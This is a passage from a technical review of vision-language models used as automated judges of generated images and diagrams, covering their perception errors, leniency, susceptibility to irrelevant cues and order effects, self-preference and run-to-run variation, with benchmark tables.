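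Two benchmarks from 2026 come closer to comparing a candidate with a reference. In *VLM-SubtleBench*, Kim, Lee and Park (2026) asked questions about pairs of very similar images, such as which object has disappeared or which picture contains more people. People answered 95.5% correctly and GPT-5 in its reasoning mode (2025) answered 77.8% correctly, while guessing would have scored 43.3%. The model was weakest on changes in position, at 59.9%, which is worrying if it is used to judge diagrams.

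Another test used simple coloured shapes to find out when GPT-4o (2024) starts to miss changes. GPT-4o almost always identified the shape that had disappeared from a scene of four or fewer, but its accuracy fell below 60% with more than 32 shapes. It needed a brightness change of about 25% to do well and was close to guessing at 5%. Stronger models will have different limits, but a crowded circuit diagram is probably harder than a simple one for any judge.

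*VDiff-Bench* (Wan, Zheng and Chang, 2026) tested newer models on 1,756 questions. Each question shows two images and offers four statements: one true difference, two false ones, and "no difference", which is always wrong.

| Model | All questions | Changed text | Added or removed objects | Answered "no difference" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 89.6% | 92.8% | 75.1% | 1.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 (2026) | 89.2% | 92.3% | 73.6% | 3.4% |
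| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 84.4% | 86.0% | 61.7% | 5.2% |
| Grok 4.3 (2026) | 67.3% | 90.0% | 68.7% | 21.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B (2025) | 48.9% | 66.5% | 52.7% | 36.8% |

The best models now rarely overlook a difference completely, while the small model does so in more than a third of the questions. A judge that finds no difference between a wrong candidate and the reference will probably accept the candidate, so this error makes judges lenient. Grok would be a better judge of diagrams than its overall score suggests, because it loses most of its points on image noise and smoothed textures, which rarely affect whether a diagram is correct.

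Models still have difficulty with added and removed objects. No model got more than 79.6% of these questions right, and even that score overstates the models' skill, because the wording gave away some of the answers. A guesser using only the capitals and punctuation of the four statements would have got 61.2%, about the same as GPT-5.4 got with the images. The questions also indicate what to look for, whereas a judge comparing a candidate with a reference has to find a missing bond or arrow by itself.

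Misreading an image can also make a judge too strict. In one SketchJudge flowchart, a student drew a decision diamond slightly rotated, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reported it as a parallelogram. The flowchart had other errors, so the verdict was still right, but the same misreading could have led the model to reject a correct drawing.

### Marking, cropping and tools

If the judge overlooks details, directing its attention to them may help. Kim and colleagues (2025) tried several ways of doing this with GPT-5 in its non-reasoning mode, which got 71.3% of the questions right without help.

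| Method | All questions | Missing or added objects | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| no help | 71.3% | 75.4% | 84.5% |
| boxes around the areas that differ most | 71.5% | 86.5% | 77.8% |
| an extra image of the pixel differences | 71.2% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| both images joined side by side | 68.2% | 75.5% | 81.2% |
| a written description of the differences first | 71.0% | 81.3% | 83.5% |
| reasoning before the answer | 73.1% | 80.2% | 86.1% |

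A program drew boxes where the pixels of the two images differed most. The boxes helped a lot with missing objects but hurt elsewhere, so the overall score hardly changed. This method works when one image is an edited copy of the other, but it would draw boxes around almost everything in two flowcharts with different layouts. Joining the images side by side lowered the score, so sending the reference and the candidate separately seems better.

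Describing the differences first didn't help overall because the model often wrote that there were none. It then based its answer on that description, even though it was given both images again. A judge that starts with "the candidate matches the reference" could go wrong in the same way.

Cropping and zooming make a small label take up more of the picture that the model receives. GPT-4o's trouble with small objects in crowded scenes is only indirect evidence that this should help. Knowing where to crop is difficult, but a checklist can partly solve this, because a question about the axis labels also indicates which part of the chart to enlarge. However, the judge can't read a bar's value from a crop that shows only the top of the bar, because it also needs the axis.

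A judge can also choose its own tools. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Agentic Framework for Evaluating Conditional Image Generation*, built such a judge, called CIGEval. It breaks the grading into a few questions, for instance whether the new object matches its reference photo and whether the background is unchanged. For each question it can call a tool that

- finds a named object and returns its position,
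- finds where the pixels of two images differ,
- darkens everything outside a chosen area, or
- lists the objects in an image with their attributes and relations.

It then gives each question a score from 0 to 10, and the lowest one becomes the score for the image.

In one example, a generator had to replace a pair of glasses with the pair in a reference photo. Without tools, GPT-4o (2024) judged the glasses fairly similar and scored the result 0.7 out of 1, although people had scored it low. With the tools, it located the glasses in both pictures, darkened the rest, detected differences in shape and design, and scored the result 0.3.

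On average, the tools helped GPT-4o less, raising its correlation with human ratings from 0.446 to 0.463 across 4,801 images. The human raters' correlation with each other was 0.47, which left little room to improve. The tools helped the small Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) much more, raising its correlation from 0.252 to 0.378. A correlation can't show whether the tools made the judge less lenient, because adding two points to every score doesn't change the correlation.

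When the researchers removed one tool at a time, the object finder mattered most and the pixel comparison least. This is encouraging for diagrams, because the object finder could still locate a label in a new layout, where a pixel comparison would be of little use. The tools can make mistakes, however. If the object finder highlights the wrong label, the judge may grade the wrong part of the picture.

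### When plausible looks replace checking

Sometimes a judge doesn't check for an error it could detect. That may be why Qwen2.5-VL-72B accepted the bar chart with the axis mark for 40 labelled 50, but it may instead have misread the number. Asking the model to read out the axis labels would help distinguish these explanations. If it reads "50" correctly and still accepts the chart, zooming in won't help.

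Other wrong drawings that passed also look right at first glance. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted a diagram of the forces on a ball at rest, even though the arrows' lengths didn't balance and the ball would have moved. Su and colleagues suggest that the diagram passed because all the forces were there and pointed roughly the right way. Claude 3.7 Sonnet accepted a triangle in which the student had drawn a line to the middle of the opposite side instead of the line that halves the angle. The two lines are close together in that triangle. Qwen2.5-VL-72B accepted a line that looked parallel to another, although the student had left out the required construction marks.

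These examples are hand-picked, so we can't infer from them how often this happens, but they fit a broader pattern in SketchJudge. When judges rejected a drawing, they were good at identifying conspicuous errors, like a wrong chart type or a missing flowchart step, but much worse at identifying errors of scale in physics diagrams, which are visible only by comparing one part of the drawing with another.

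*ImagenWorld* (2026) similarly found that its VLM judge agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other on whether a generated image fitted the prompt, but was too lenient about visual defects such as unreadable text and misaligned layouts. This leniency matters for exam diagrams, where an unreadable label is a serious error.

Models that judge text also miss plausible inventions. In *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026), GPT-4o (2024) and human annotators looked for errors in 120 descriptions of scientific figures. GPT-4o flagged invented content in only 7% of the descriptions where people had found it. It may have labeled some inventions as other errors, since it reported some kind of accuracy error wherever people had. It was too strict about omissions, often flagging descriptions that didn't mention the chart's purpose or axes. Its overall scores averaged 15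 points lower than the human ones, so a judge can give low scores on average and still miss important errors.

Narrow questions are the most promising remedy here, because the judge can't answer "What number is next to the fourth mark?" from a general impression. Elfatairy and colleagues compared them with a single question about the whole prompt, and all eight judges agreed better with people when answering the narrow questions. Qwen3-VL-32B's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, rose from 0.48 to 0.74, and InternVL3-8B's rose from 0.25 to 0.60. Using a larger model, Qwen3-VL-32B instead of the 8B version, added only 0.05. The test didn't include a reference image, which already provides some of the same help, so the gain may be smaller when there is one.

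### A tendency to say yes

Some leniency may come from a tendency to answer yes regardless of the image. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (2026) describes this bias in VLMs across many yes-or-no tasks. Researchers often attribute it to unbalanced training data, but according to the paper, this explanation is tentative.

The bias towards yes isn't universal, at least among text-only models. *RBCorr* (2026) found a moderate preference for "No" on yes-or-no questions in all the language models it tested, and larger versions were usually more balanced. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some models lean strongly towards yes and others strongly towards no. This variation fits the SketchJudge results better than a general preference for yes, which can't explain why nine of the 16 judges were more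 strict than lenient. The prompt may have contributed to the strictness, since it lists possible types of error and so encourages the judge to find one.

A simple way to measure a judge's preference for "yes" is to show it candidates that are obviously wrong, such as a photo of a beach for the bar-chart task. If it accepts any of these, the problem isn't poor perception. A checklist can include a similar test by making "no" the right answer to some questions. Otherwise, a judge that always says "yes" gives every image full marks.

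But those questions need plain wording. To check for "a non-wooden bench", Elfatairy and colleagues asked either whether the bench was wooden or whether it was non-wooden. All eight judges agreed less with people when the questions contained the negation. Qwen3-VL-32B's kappa fell from 0.74 to 0.67, and InternVL3.5-8B's from 0.69 to 0.50. The negation changes the right answer from no to yes, so a preference for yes could be part of the reason, but the negation itself may also have confused the judges.

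If a judge is too lenient or too strict, raising or lowering the threshold for its yes-probability can compensate. This doesn't make the judge better at telling correct images from wrong ones, and changing the prompt often doesn't either.

### Stricter wording and rubrics

An evaluator who finds a judge too lenient may add a sentence such as "Be strict and reject the image if anything is wrong". The judge will probably accept fewer wrong images, but it may also start rejecting correct ones for a slightly crooked line. To check whether the new prompt helps, the evaluator can compare the factor 1 − FNR − FPR before and after the change. The factor stays about the same if one error rate rises by about as much as the other falls.

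By this measure, the rubric that Su and colleagues tested did little. The pass rates are for a generator with 20% correct images.

| Judge (2025) | Factor, basic → rubric | Pass rate, basic → rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.55 → 0.53 | 29.8% → 28.6% |
| GLM-4.6V | 0.36 → 0.39 | 22.0% → 30.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.30 → 0.32 | 24.6% → 25.9% |

The factor changed by at most 0.03, yet GLM-4.6V's pass rate rose by 8 points. Someone who switched prompts between evaluating two versions of a generator could mistake this rise for an improvement in the generator. The rubric also made GLM-4.6V more lenient, although a list of conditions that an image must meet sounds stricter, but the step-by-step prompt made Gemini stricter.

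Which prompt is better can depend on how often the generator's images are correct. On SketchJudge, where 46% of the drawings are correct, GLM was slightly more accurate with the rubric (70.2%) than with the basic prompt (69.2%). If only 20% of the images were correct and GLM's error rates on correct and wrong images stayed the same, the basic prompt would be more accurate, at 78% against 74%. There would then be four times as many wrong images as correct ones, so accepting too many wrong images would lower accuracy more than rejecting a few extra correct ones.

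Another way to reduce leniency is to require two different judges to accept an image. Bhatnagar counted an image as correct only if both the VLM and the object detector passed it. When he had 50 of the accepted images checked by hand, all 50 were correct. But either judge can reject a good image. If two judges had GPT-5's rates from SketchJudge and made independent errors, together they would accept 0.231² ≈ 5% of the wrong images and reject 1 − 0.802² ≈ 36% of the correct ones. The gap between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong images would rise only from 0.57 to 0.59. Requiring both judges to accept therefore makes sense for choosing textbook images, where printing a wrong image does more harm than discarding a correct one, but it would hardly improve a comparison between generators.

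## Bias from things that should not matter

A judge is biased, in this sense, when something unrelated to correctness changes its verdict. Two judges can have the same error rates even if only one is biased. One might reject correct charts at random, so that every generator loses about the same share of them, while the other rejects correct charts with a logo in the corner and so penalises whichever generator adds logos.

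To test for bias, an evaluator changes only that thing and compares the verdicts. If J is the judge, x the image and T a change that leaves its correctness alone, an unbiased judge gives

J(T(x)) = J(x)

To show bias, an alteration must be irrelevant to the task, which can be hard to ensure. Brightening a chart, for instance, is irrelevant unless the task specified its colours. A judge may also give different verdicts on an identical input, so the alteration must change verdicts more often than repeating the question does.

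### An audit of image-editing judges

Huang, Song and Chen (2026), in *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, ran this test on judges of AI-edited images. Each of their 1,196 samples consists of a source image, an instruction and an edited version. The judge rates the edit from 1 to 10 on following the instruction, on quality, and on preserving everything else. They tried 13 irrelevant cues:

- Six change the pixels: stronger colours, more brightness, a warm filter, a black border, a watermark, or a band of text along the top.
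- Four add something in relation to the edited area: a red box around it, an enlarged inset of it, a caption repeating the instruction, or a small sticker somewhere else.
- Two change the prompt, which either names the model that made the edit or falsely states that earlier reviewers rated it very highly.
- One swaps the order of two edits when the judge compares them.

As a sham control, the researchers re-saved the images as high-quality JPEGs, which alters the file but nothing a person would notice. They also had each judge rate 200 unchanged samples again. Gemini 3.5 Flash changed its rating for following the instruction by an average of 1.8 points when the prompt named the editing model, but it changed its rating by about as much when the image had only been re-saved, so the 1.8-point change doesn't by itself show a bias.

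The five judges were four models from 2026 and VIEScore, an older grading method that runs on GPT-4o (2024). The table shows how some of the cues changed the average quality rating.

| Cue | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Kimi K2.5 | Qwen3.5-Plus | VIEScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| false praise from reviewers | +0.62 | +0.41 | +0.50 | +0.42 | +0.48 |
| name of the editing model | −0.13 | −0.05 | +0.10 | +0.18 | +0.01 |
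| stronger colours | −0.10 | −0.17 | −0.07 | −0.08 | +0.02 |
| watermark | −0.32 | −0.28 | +0.02 | −0.38 | −0.25 |
| band of text | −1.07 | −0.77 | −0.58 | −0.97 | −0.55 |
| red box | −0.95 | −1.17 | −0.55 | −0.64 | −0.25 |
| sticker | −1.06 | −1.41 | −0.88 | −1.26 | −0.82 |

The sticker covers at most 4% of the picture, yet it changed every judge's ratings more than any of the six pixel cues did. A shift of half a point or a point would change a yes-or-no verdict only for borderline images, but a benchmark may contain many such images.

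It's debatable whether the sticker is irrelevant. A judge that has to check whether the rest of the image was preserved has good reason to mark down a sticker that wasn't in the source. Huang and colleagues had people check 30 examples of each visual cue, but they acknowledge that this check covered only whether the requested edit had changed, not whether the whole picture was as good as before. The sticker also lowered the ratings for following the instruction by 0.6 to 1.0 points, which is harder to justify. The false praise is the clearest case of bias because it doesn't change the image.

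The totals below exclude the enlarged inset because it failed the researchers' checks. People thought it had changed the edit at least slightly in 11 of 30 examples, compared with none of the 30 re-saved images.

### Agreement with people

Huang and colleagues also measured how each cue affected the correlation between the judges' ratings and human ratings. They made 15 comparisons per cue, one for each combination of the five judges and three ratings. They found 34 significant changes across the cues, of which 33 were decreases.

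| Where the cue is | Cues | Comparisons | Significant decreases |
|---|---|---|---|
| prompt | 2 | 30 | 4 |
| pixels | 6 | 90 | 13 |
| edited content | 3 | 45 | 16 |
| total | 11 | 165 | 33 |

The cues lowered agreement in a fifth of the comparisons, and most of the others showed no clear change. It is not very surprising that agreement fell more often than it rose, because the people had rated the images without the cues. A cue that raises some of the model's ratings and lowers others will nearly always weaken their correlation with the human ratings, while a cue that moves every rating by the same amount will not affect it.

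The red box had the most consistent effect across the two sets of images used for this comparison, lowering the correlation in 9 of 10 cases. Evaluators who mark up images to direct a judge's attention, as Kim and colleagues did with their boxes, therefore need to check that the marks don't change the verdicts on their own.

A false majority opinion did more damage when the judges compared two edits. The prompt stated that 90% of human evaluators preferred one of them. Agreement with people fell for all five judges, by 19.2 to 28.6 percentage points, when the prompt named the edit people had actually rejected, and rose for all five, by 4.2 to 25.5 points, when it named the edit they had preferred. A similar statement could get into a real prompt by accident, for example if a second judge receives the first judge's verdict. The second judge's agreement would then be poor evidence that the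 first was right.

The cues can also change a ranking. Huang and colleagues added the band of text to one editing model's images at a time and left the other models' images unchanged. In a set with 17 editing models, this changed which model came first under all five judges. In a set with eight, none of the cues they tried changed the winner. Whether a cue changes the winner probably depends on how close the leading models are, but a visible label on one company's images could decide a close contest.

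### Changes that should matter

A judge that says yes to every image would pass all these tests, because its verdict never changes. A bias test therefore needs to be paired with one in which the change matters and should affect the verdict. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) combines both kinds of test. It covers 26 judges and 1,804 items, most of which contain a question, an image and a written answer. The judge scores the answer from 1 to 10, so the benchmark doesn't involve grading generated images.

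Five of its nine changes should lower the score. They replace the image with a black one, delete the question, do both, or swap in an unrelated question or image. If y is the original score and ŷ the score after the change, the measure is

Bias-Deviation = average of max(y − ŷ, 0) / (y − 1), for items with y above 1

This value is the drop in score as a share of the largest possible drop. If an answer's score falls from 9 to 3 when its image is removed, the value is 6/8 = 0.75. Higher is better, despite the name.

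The other four changes should make no difference: adding a description of the image to the question, adding an unrelated image to a text-only task, altering the image's appearance, and printing words from the question on it. For these, the measure is

Bias-Conformity = average of 1 − |y − ŷ| / max(y − 1, 10 − y)

A value of 1 means that the score never changed. A fall from 9 to 8 gives 1 − 1/8 = 0.875.

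| Judge (2025) | Black image (Deviation) | Unrelated image (Deviation) | Unrelated question (Deviation) | Altered appearance (Conformity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.19 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.99 | 0.86 |

The four judges look almost equally good in the last column, and all of them reacted when the question didn't fit the answer, but they differed in how they used the image. With an unrelated image, GPT-5.1 lowered its scores by only 30% of what was possible, so a typical 9 would have dropped to about 6.6. It may have graded the answers largely on how plausible they sounded.

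Reasoning before the answer helped most of the models that Lee and colleagues tested both with and without it. Across all nine changes, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.86 with reasoning and 0.82 without. But the small Qwen3-VL-8B (2025) did worse in its reasoning version, at 0.66 against 0.74 for the version without reasoning.

Both measures become simpler for a yes-or-no judge. If we count a yes as 2 and a no as 1, on a scale that ends at 2, Bias-Deviation is the share of yeses that turn into noes, and Bias-Conformity is the share of verdicts that stay the same. An evaluator could use Bias-Deviation to check whether a judge uses its reference, by replacing the reference with one from a different task and keeping the candidate the same. If most of the yeses stay yeses, the judge is either solving the task without the reference or not checking much.

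A judge whose scores vary from run to run gets a Bias-Conformity below 1 even if it has no bias, so the metric doesn't separate bias from ordinary randomness. Bias-Conformity scores, like the ratings in the editing audit, need to be compared with repeated runs on unchanged inputs.

### Images the judge should ignore

*It's Not What the Image Shows* tested a different kind of irrelevant input, an extra image that the judge doesn't need. The judges labeled how a sentence uses an idiom. In "my grandfather kicked the bucket", the phrase is figurative even if the sentence comes with a picture of someone kicking a real bucket. The pictures were AI-generated, but the judges weren't grading them.

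The study collected 52,000 labels from 13 VLMs, which each labeled 200 sentences under 20 combinations of prompt and image. In the main comparison, the models were told to ignore the image, but adding a fitting image still changed 20.5% of the labels, and adding a misleading one changed 19.4%.

Almost any change to a prompt alters some answers, so the researchers measured a baseline for those figures by keeping the image and deleting only the paragraph about ignoring it. That changed 11.6% of the labels. The image had a larger effect than deleting the paragraph for all 13 models, although the gap was small for some. For GPT-5.2 (2025), a fitting image changed 10.0% of the labels and deleting the paragraph changed 7.7%.

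The images did not pull labels towards what they showed, although the researchers had expected them to. When the fitting and misleading images led to different labels, only 37% of the differences were in the direction of the misleading image. Agreement with people was about the same with no image (54.4%), a fitting image (53.7%) and a misleading image (54.7%). The image made the models wrong on some sentences and right on others, in roughly equal numbers.

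An unnecessary image could similarly change many verdicts without changing the pass rate, for example by turning 50 yeses into noes and 50 noes into yeses. An evaluator would have to compare the verdicts image by image to detect this. Both pictures in this study related to the idiom, so the study doesn't show whether a completely unrelated picture would have the same effect. But it does give some reason to leave images the judge doesn't need, such as worked examples from other tasks, out of the prompt.

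### Order and position

The order of the images can influence which one a judge picks. Seo (2026), in *When the Judge Acts*, had VLMs pick the best of several generated images for 300 prompts about different cultures. A judge with 4 billion parameters picked the first image 49% of the time, compared with 28% expected by chance, and changed its choice on 60% of the prompts when the images were reordered. A judge with 8 billion parameters showed almost no such preference.

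Larger models aren't always safe, though. In Huang and colleagues' audit, swapping the order of two edits reversed 60.9% of the verdicts of Qwen3.5-Plus (2026), while repeating the question in the same order reversed only 10.5%. Random verdicts would reverse about half the time. A judge can therefore be consistent when the order is fixed and still depend heavily on that order.

*MEDit-Bench* (2026) gives a video example of how to separate the effect of position from that of content. The judge compared a human edit with an AI edit and preferred the human one 55.6% of the time when it came first, but only 20.2% when it came second. The average, 37.9%, estimates how often the human edit would win without a position effect. Coming first added 17.7 points to that average, half the difference between the two rates. Testing only the first order would have made it look as if the judge preferred the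 human edits.

Average accuracy can hide a judge's sensitivity to the order of the options. In *VisionQ* (2026), judges chose among crops of images that various computer vision methods had produced. Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) picked the same crop in every order on 64.7% of the questions, and the small Gemma-4-E4B (2026) did so on 20.4%. Random choices would give 13.8%. Yet averaging over the orders changed no judge's accuracy by more than 3.7 points.

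The usual remedy for order bias is to show the model the two images in both orders and keep a verdict only if the same image wins both times. Huang and colleagues tested this on pairs where people had a clear preference.

| Judge | Pairs with a winner, one order → both orders | Accuracy on those pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 92.7% → 80.8% | 84.5% → 89.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (2026) | 83.6% → 76.7% | 88.5% → 91.4% |
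| Kimi K2.5 (2026) | 97.7% → 79.4% | 87.8% → 92.8% |
| VIEScore with GPT-4o (2024) | 94.3% → 63.5% | 72.6% → 82.7% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus (2026) | 98.1% → 31.1% | 49.9% → 36.7% |

Four judges became more accurate, but partly because the rule discards pairs that are hard to decide. It doesn't correct any verdicts. For Qwen3.5-Plus it discarded two thirds of the pairs, and the judge was wrong on most of the rest. Seo found that the rule was useful for the smaller judge, whose choices were much better than random when they stayed the same after reordering, but that it mostly discarded good decisions by the larger judge.

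### Position when the roles are fixed

A judge that sees a reference and one candidate grades only the candidate, so it can't favour a generator because that generator's image came first. The 60.9% for Qwen3.5-Plus comes from choices between two edits and doesn't apply to this kind of judge. Swapping the images to remove bias would make little sense without also swapping their labels, because the judge would then grade the reference.

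The order of the images could still make the judge stricter or more lenient, depending on whether it receives the reference first or second. If the order is the same for every candidate, this effect should be similar for most generators. It would mainly distort comparisons of pass rates between evaluations that used different orders. An evaluator can test for it by swapping the two images, along with their labels, and counting how many verdicts change.

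### Favouring one's own family

GPT-5 often grades images from OpenAI's generators, and Gemini models often grade images from Google's. These judges may favour images from their own company's generators, but high scores alone are weak evidence of bias, since those images may simply be better. To account for this, *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which is about text, compares a judge's scores for its own answers with more trustworthy scores for the same answers.

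Pass rates can mislead in that comparison because the same error rates can inflate a weak generator's pass rate more than a strong one's. The judge may then appear to favor a weak generator from its own family even if it treats all generators alike. Comparing the judge's FPR and FNR for its own family with those for other families avoids this problem.

Judges seem to favour their own text. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), judges favoured a related model by 5 to 11 percentage points in nine of twelve pairings. GPT-5 (2025) showed the largest preference, for GPT-4's answers. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026), twelve VLMs each captioned 4,500 photos, then each scored all 54,000 captions, once with human-written reference captions and once without.

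Koyama and colleagues rescaled each judge's average scores so that all judges had the same mean and spread, which removes general leniency. They then did the same for the scores each caption writer received, which removes differences in quality. The result measures how much higher a judge scores a writer than the other judges do. After these adjustments, all twelve models scored their own captions higher than the average judge did, with or without references, so a reference doesn't remove the preference. InternVL2.5-8B (2024) had the highest value, 3.02. These values are in units of the spread among the judges, so a high value could still mean a small difference in points.

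Koyama and colleagues suspect that judges overrate text they would be likely to write themselves. It's less clear why a VLM would favour pictures from another model by the same company, and the evidence on generated images is more reassuring. *VIF-Bench* (2026) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash (both 2025) score the same images on a 10-point scale.

| Generator | Company | GPT-5's score | Gemini 2.5 Flash's score |
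|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1.5 | OpenAI | 7.55 | 7.65 |
| GPT-Image-1 | OpenAI | 7.49 | 7.60 |
| Nano Banana | Google | 7.21 | 7.06 |
| Nano Banana Pro | Google | 7.13 | 6.80 |
| Qwen-Image-2511 | Alibaba | 4.84 | 5.04 |

Gemini gave Google's generators lower scores than GPT-5 did, and OpenAI's slightly higher ones, which is the opposite of what we would expect if each judge favored its own company's generators. In *MDMR-Bench*, replacing Gemini 3 Pro (2025) with GPT-5.4 (2026) as the judge left the same three generators at the top, one from OpenAI and two from Google. Gemini had written the checklists in both cases, though, so that test only shows that changing which model answered the questions made little difference.

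### A judge that was also a contestant

*CHARTANNO* (Chen, Shao and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.4 both as the judge and as one of the ten models it tested, so GPT-5.4 graded its own charts. The models wrote code to add notes, arrows or highlights to existing charts, and a program turned the code into pictures. The judge received the instruction, the resulting chart and a reference chart. This is close to grading a generated image, but code produces cleaner lines and text than many image generators do.

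To choose a judge, the researchers compared GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro (all 2026) with three human raters on 90 charts. The models' scores correlated with the human scores at 0.87, 0.83 and 0.75, respectively. All three models then judged 1,500 charts, 300 from each of five models that included the three judges. GPT-5.4's scores correlated at 0.84 with Claude's and 0.78 with Gemini's, and leaving GPT-5.4 out of the panel didn't change the ranking of the five models.

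These checks are weaker than they seem. If GPT-5.4 gave each of its own charts an extra half point, the correlations within that set of charts would not change. The ranking of the five models could also easily stay the same when two of them are much weaker than the rest. A better test would compare the average scores each judge gives each model, to see whether GPT-5.4 gives its own charts unusually high scores.

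The main results provide better evidence. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than GPT-5.4 in all twelve comparisons of meaning and design. Any bias GPT-5.4 has toward its own outputs was therefore too weak to put it first, but could still have narrowed Gemini's lead.

Judges from different companies can also disagree for reasons unrelated to family. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) had GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro (both 2026) grade the same scientific diagrams. One system, which used OpenAI's GPT Image 2 to draw, came last under GPT-6 Astra with a score of 18.3 and first under Gemini with 56.5. Its diagrams often had small errors, such as arrows that led nowhere. GPT-6 Astra failed diagrams for these errors, while Gemini overlooked them. Relying on only one of these judges could have led to a wrong conclusion about the system.

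### Hiding the source and using several vendors

The simplest protection against favouritism is to remove the generator's name from the prompt, but the gain may be small. In Huang and colleagues' audit, naming the editing model had significant effects on four of the five judges, but in different directions, and most of the shifts were under 0.2 points. A watermark or a recognisable style can also still reveal the generator. An evaluator can crop off a watermark in an empty margin, as long as the same crop is applied to every generator's images and doesn't remove part of the answer.

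Using judges from several vendors helps when their biases differ. If one judge scores OpenAI's images half a point too high and another scores them half a point too low, the average is right. Koyama and colleagues combined the scores of several VLMs in this way and reduced the preference for particular caption writers without losing agreement with people.

Combining scores can't remove a bias that all the judges share. Huang and colleagues combined their five judges by taking the median of their rescaled scores. The effect of the model's name disappeared because it had raised some judges' scores and lowered others'. The false praise still raised the combined score and the sticker still lowered it, because each had shifted every judge's score in the same direction.

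Bhatnagar found the same limit with generated images. After Qwen3-VL-8B (2025) had hidden the gap between his original and trained generators, he repeated the test with Idefics3-8B (2024), a VLM from a different family, and with a larger Qwen model. Both also accepted far more of the original generator's wrong images than of the trained one's. A majority vote among the three would therefore have repeated the mistake, and their agreement would have made the result look more trustworthy than it was. He found the error by comparing the judges' answers with human labels.

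## Different answers on different runs

A judge can accept an image in one run and reject it in the next. Some of this variation is random, and the rest comes from changes to the prompt or the model, which the evaluator may not notice. Tests for bias therefore need repeated runs as a baseline.

### Where the differences come from

The most obvious cause is sampling. A VLM gives every possible next token a probability, and the program that runs it usually draws one at random. A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. If zᵢ is the model's raw score for token i, then

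P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose that at T = 1 the only two likely tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40%. At T = 0.5 these become 69% and 31%, and as T approaches zero the first token's probability approaches 100%. "Temperature zero" therefore means always taking the most likely token. When a judge writes out its reasoning before answering, the choice of an early token can matter a lot, because a judge that starts with the axis labels may find an error that it would miss if it wrote about the bars.

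A model judge can give different verdicts on different runs, even at temperature zero. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two small OpenAI models compared 29 pairs of good text answers many times. At temperature 1, an average of 13.3% of verdicts from GPT-4o-mini (2024) differed from its majority verdict on the same pair, as did 13.9% from GPT-4.1-mini (2025). At temperature zero, the figures fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. The order of the answers also varied at random, so part of this disagreement may come from position bias rather than sampling.

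Rounding on the servers probably explains some of the remaining differences. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of an addition can change the result. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each sum rounds down. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which it adds numbers. This rarely matters unless two tokens are nearly tied. The judge may then pick the other token, and everything it writes afterwards may differ. If one token in 1,000 is that close and goes the other way, 26% of 300-token replies will diverge somewhere, though many will still reach the same verdict.

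Some large models also send each token to only a few of their internal subnetworks, and other users' requests can affect which ones. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, lists this routing, rounding and hardware changes as likely causes of differing answers, but measures only their combined effect. Hidden reasoning can make answers vary too, because the service may sample it at random whatever temperature the user requests.

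A small change to the prompt can shift the verdict in the same direction every time, so repeating the run doesn't reveal its effect. Yagubyan wrote a second prompt with the same meaning and tried both on ten questions with each judge, 20 times per question. The majority verdict changed for five of the 20 pairs of judge and question. That is a small sample, and some of those five may have been close calls anyway. *Calibrating MLLM-as-a-judge via Multimodal Bayesian Prompt Ensembles* (2025) combines several prompts for a judge of generated images, so that the result depends less on any one wording.

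The company that hosts a model can also replace it without changing its name, so an evaluator who grades one generator in March and another in June may have used two different judges. The old version may also become unavailable. Ayyagari had planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro, but the cloud platform retired the older one during the study.

### The flip rate

The flip rate is how often two runs of the same judge on the same input give different verdicts. If the judge says yes to an image with probability s, the runs can disagree in two ways, yes then no or no then yes, so

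flip rate = s(1 − s) + (1 − s)s = 2s(1 − s)

At s = 0.8, the flip rate is 32%. It peaks at 50% when s = 0.5 and falls to 2% when s = 0.99. A benchmark's flip rate is the average over its images, most of which will usually have an s close to 0 or 1.

Papers use the same term for other quantities, and the numbers differ a lot even for the same judge and image.

| What it measures | Value at s = 0.8 |
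|---|---|
| two runs disagree | 32% |
| a run goes against the judge's majority | 20% |
| three runs don't all agree | 48% |
| ten runs don't all agree | 89% |

Yagubyan uses the second definition. *LLM-as-Judge for Semantic Judging of Powerline Segmentation in UAV Inspection* (2026) uses the opposite of the last two definitions, the share of images that get the same score in every run. Adding runs can lower that share but never raise it, so it means little unless the paper also gives the number of runs.

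A strict checklist can make the overall verdict flip much more often than any single answer. Suppose an image has seven questions and the judge says yes to each with probability 0.98, independently. Each answer has a flip rate of 4%. The image passes only if all seven answers are yes, which has probability 0.98⁷ ≈ 0.87, so the overall verdict has a flip rate of 23%.

### Steady averages, unsteady verdicts

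*INFOEDIT* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 4,000 edits to infographics, such as adding a step to a process diagram. The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026), received the instruction, the original infographic and the edited one, but no correctly edited version. An edit counted as successful only if the judge answered yes to two questions, whether the change was correct and whether everything else was preserved.

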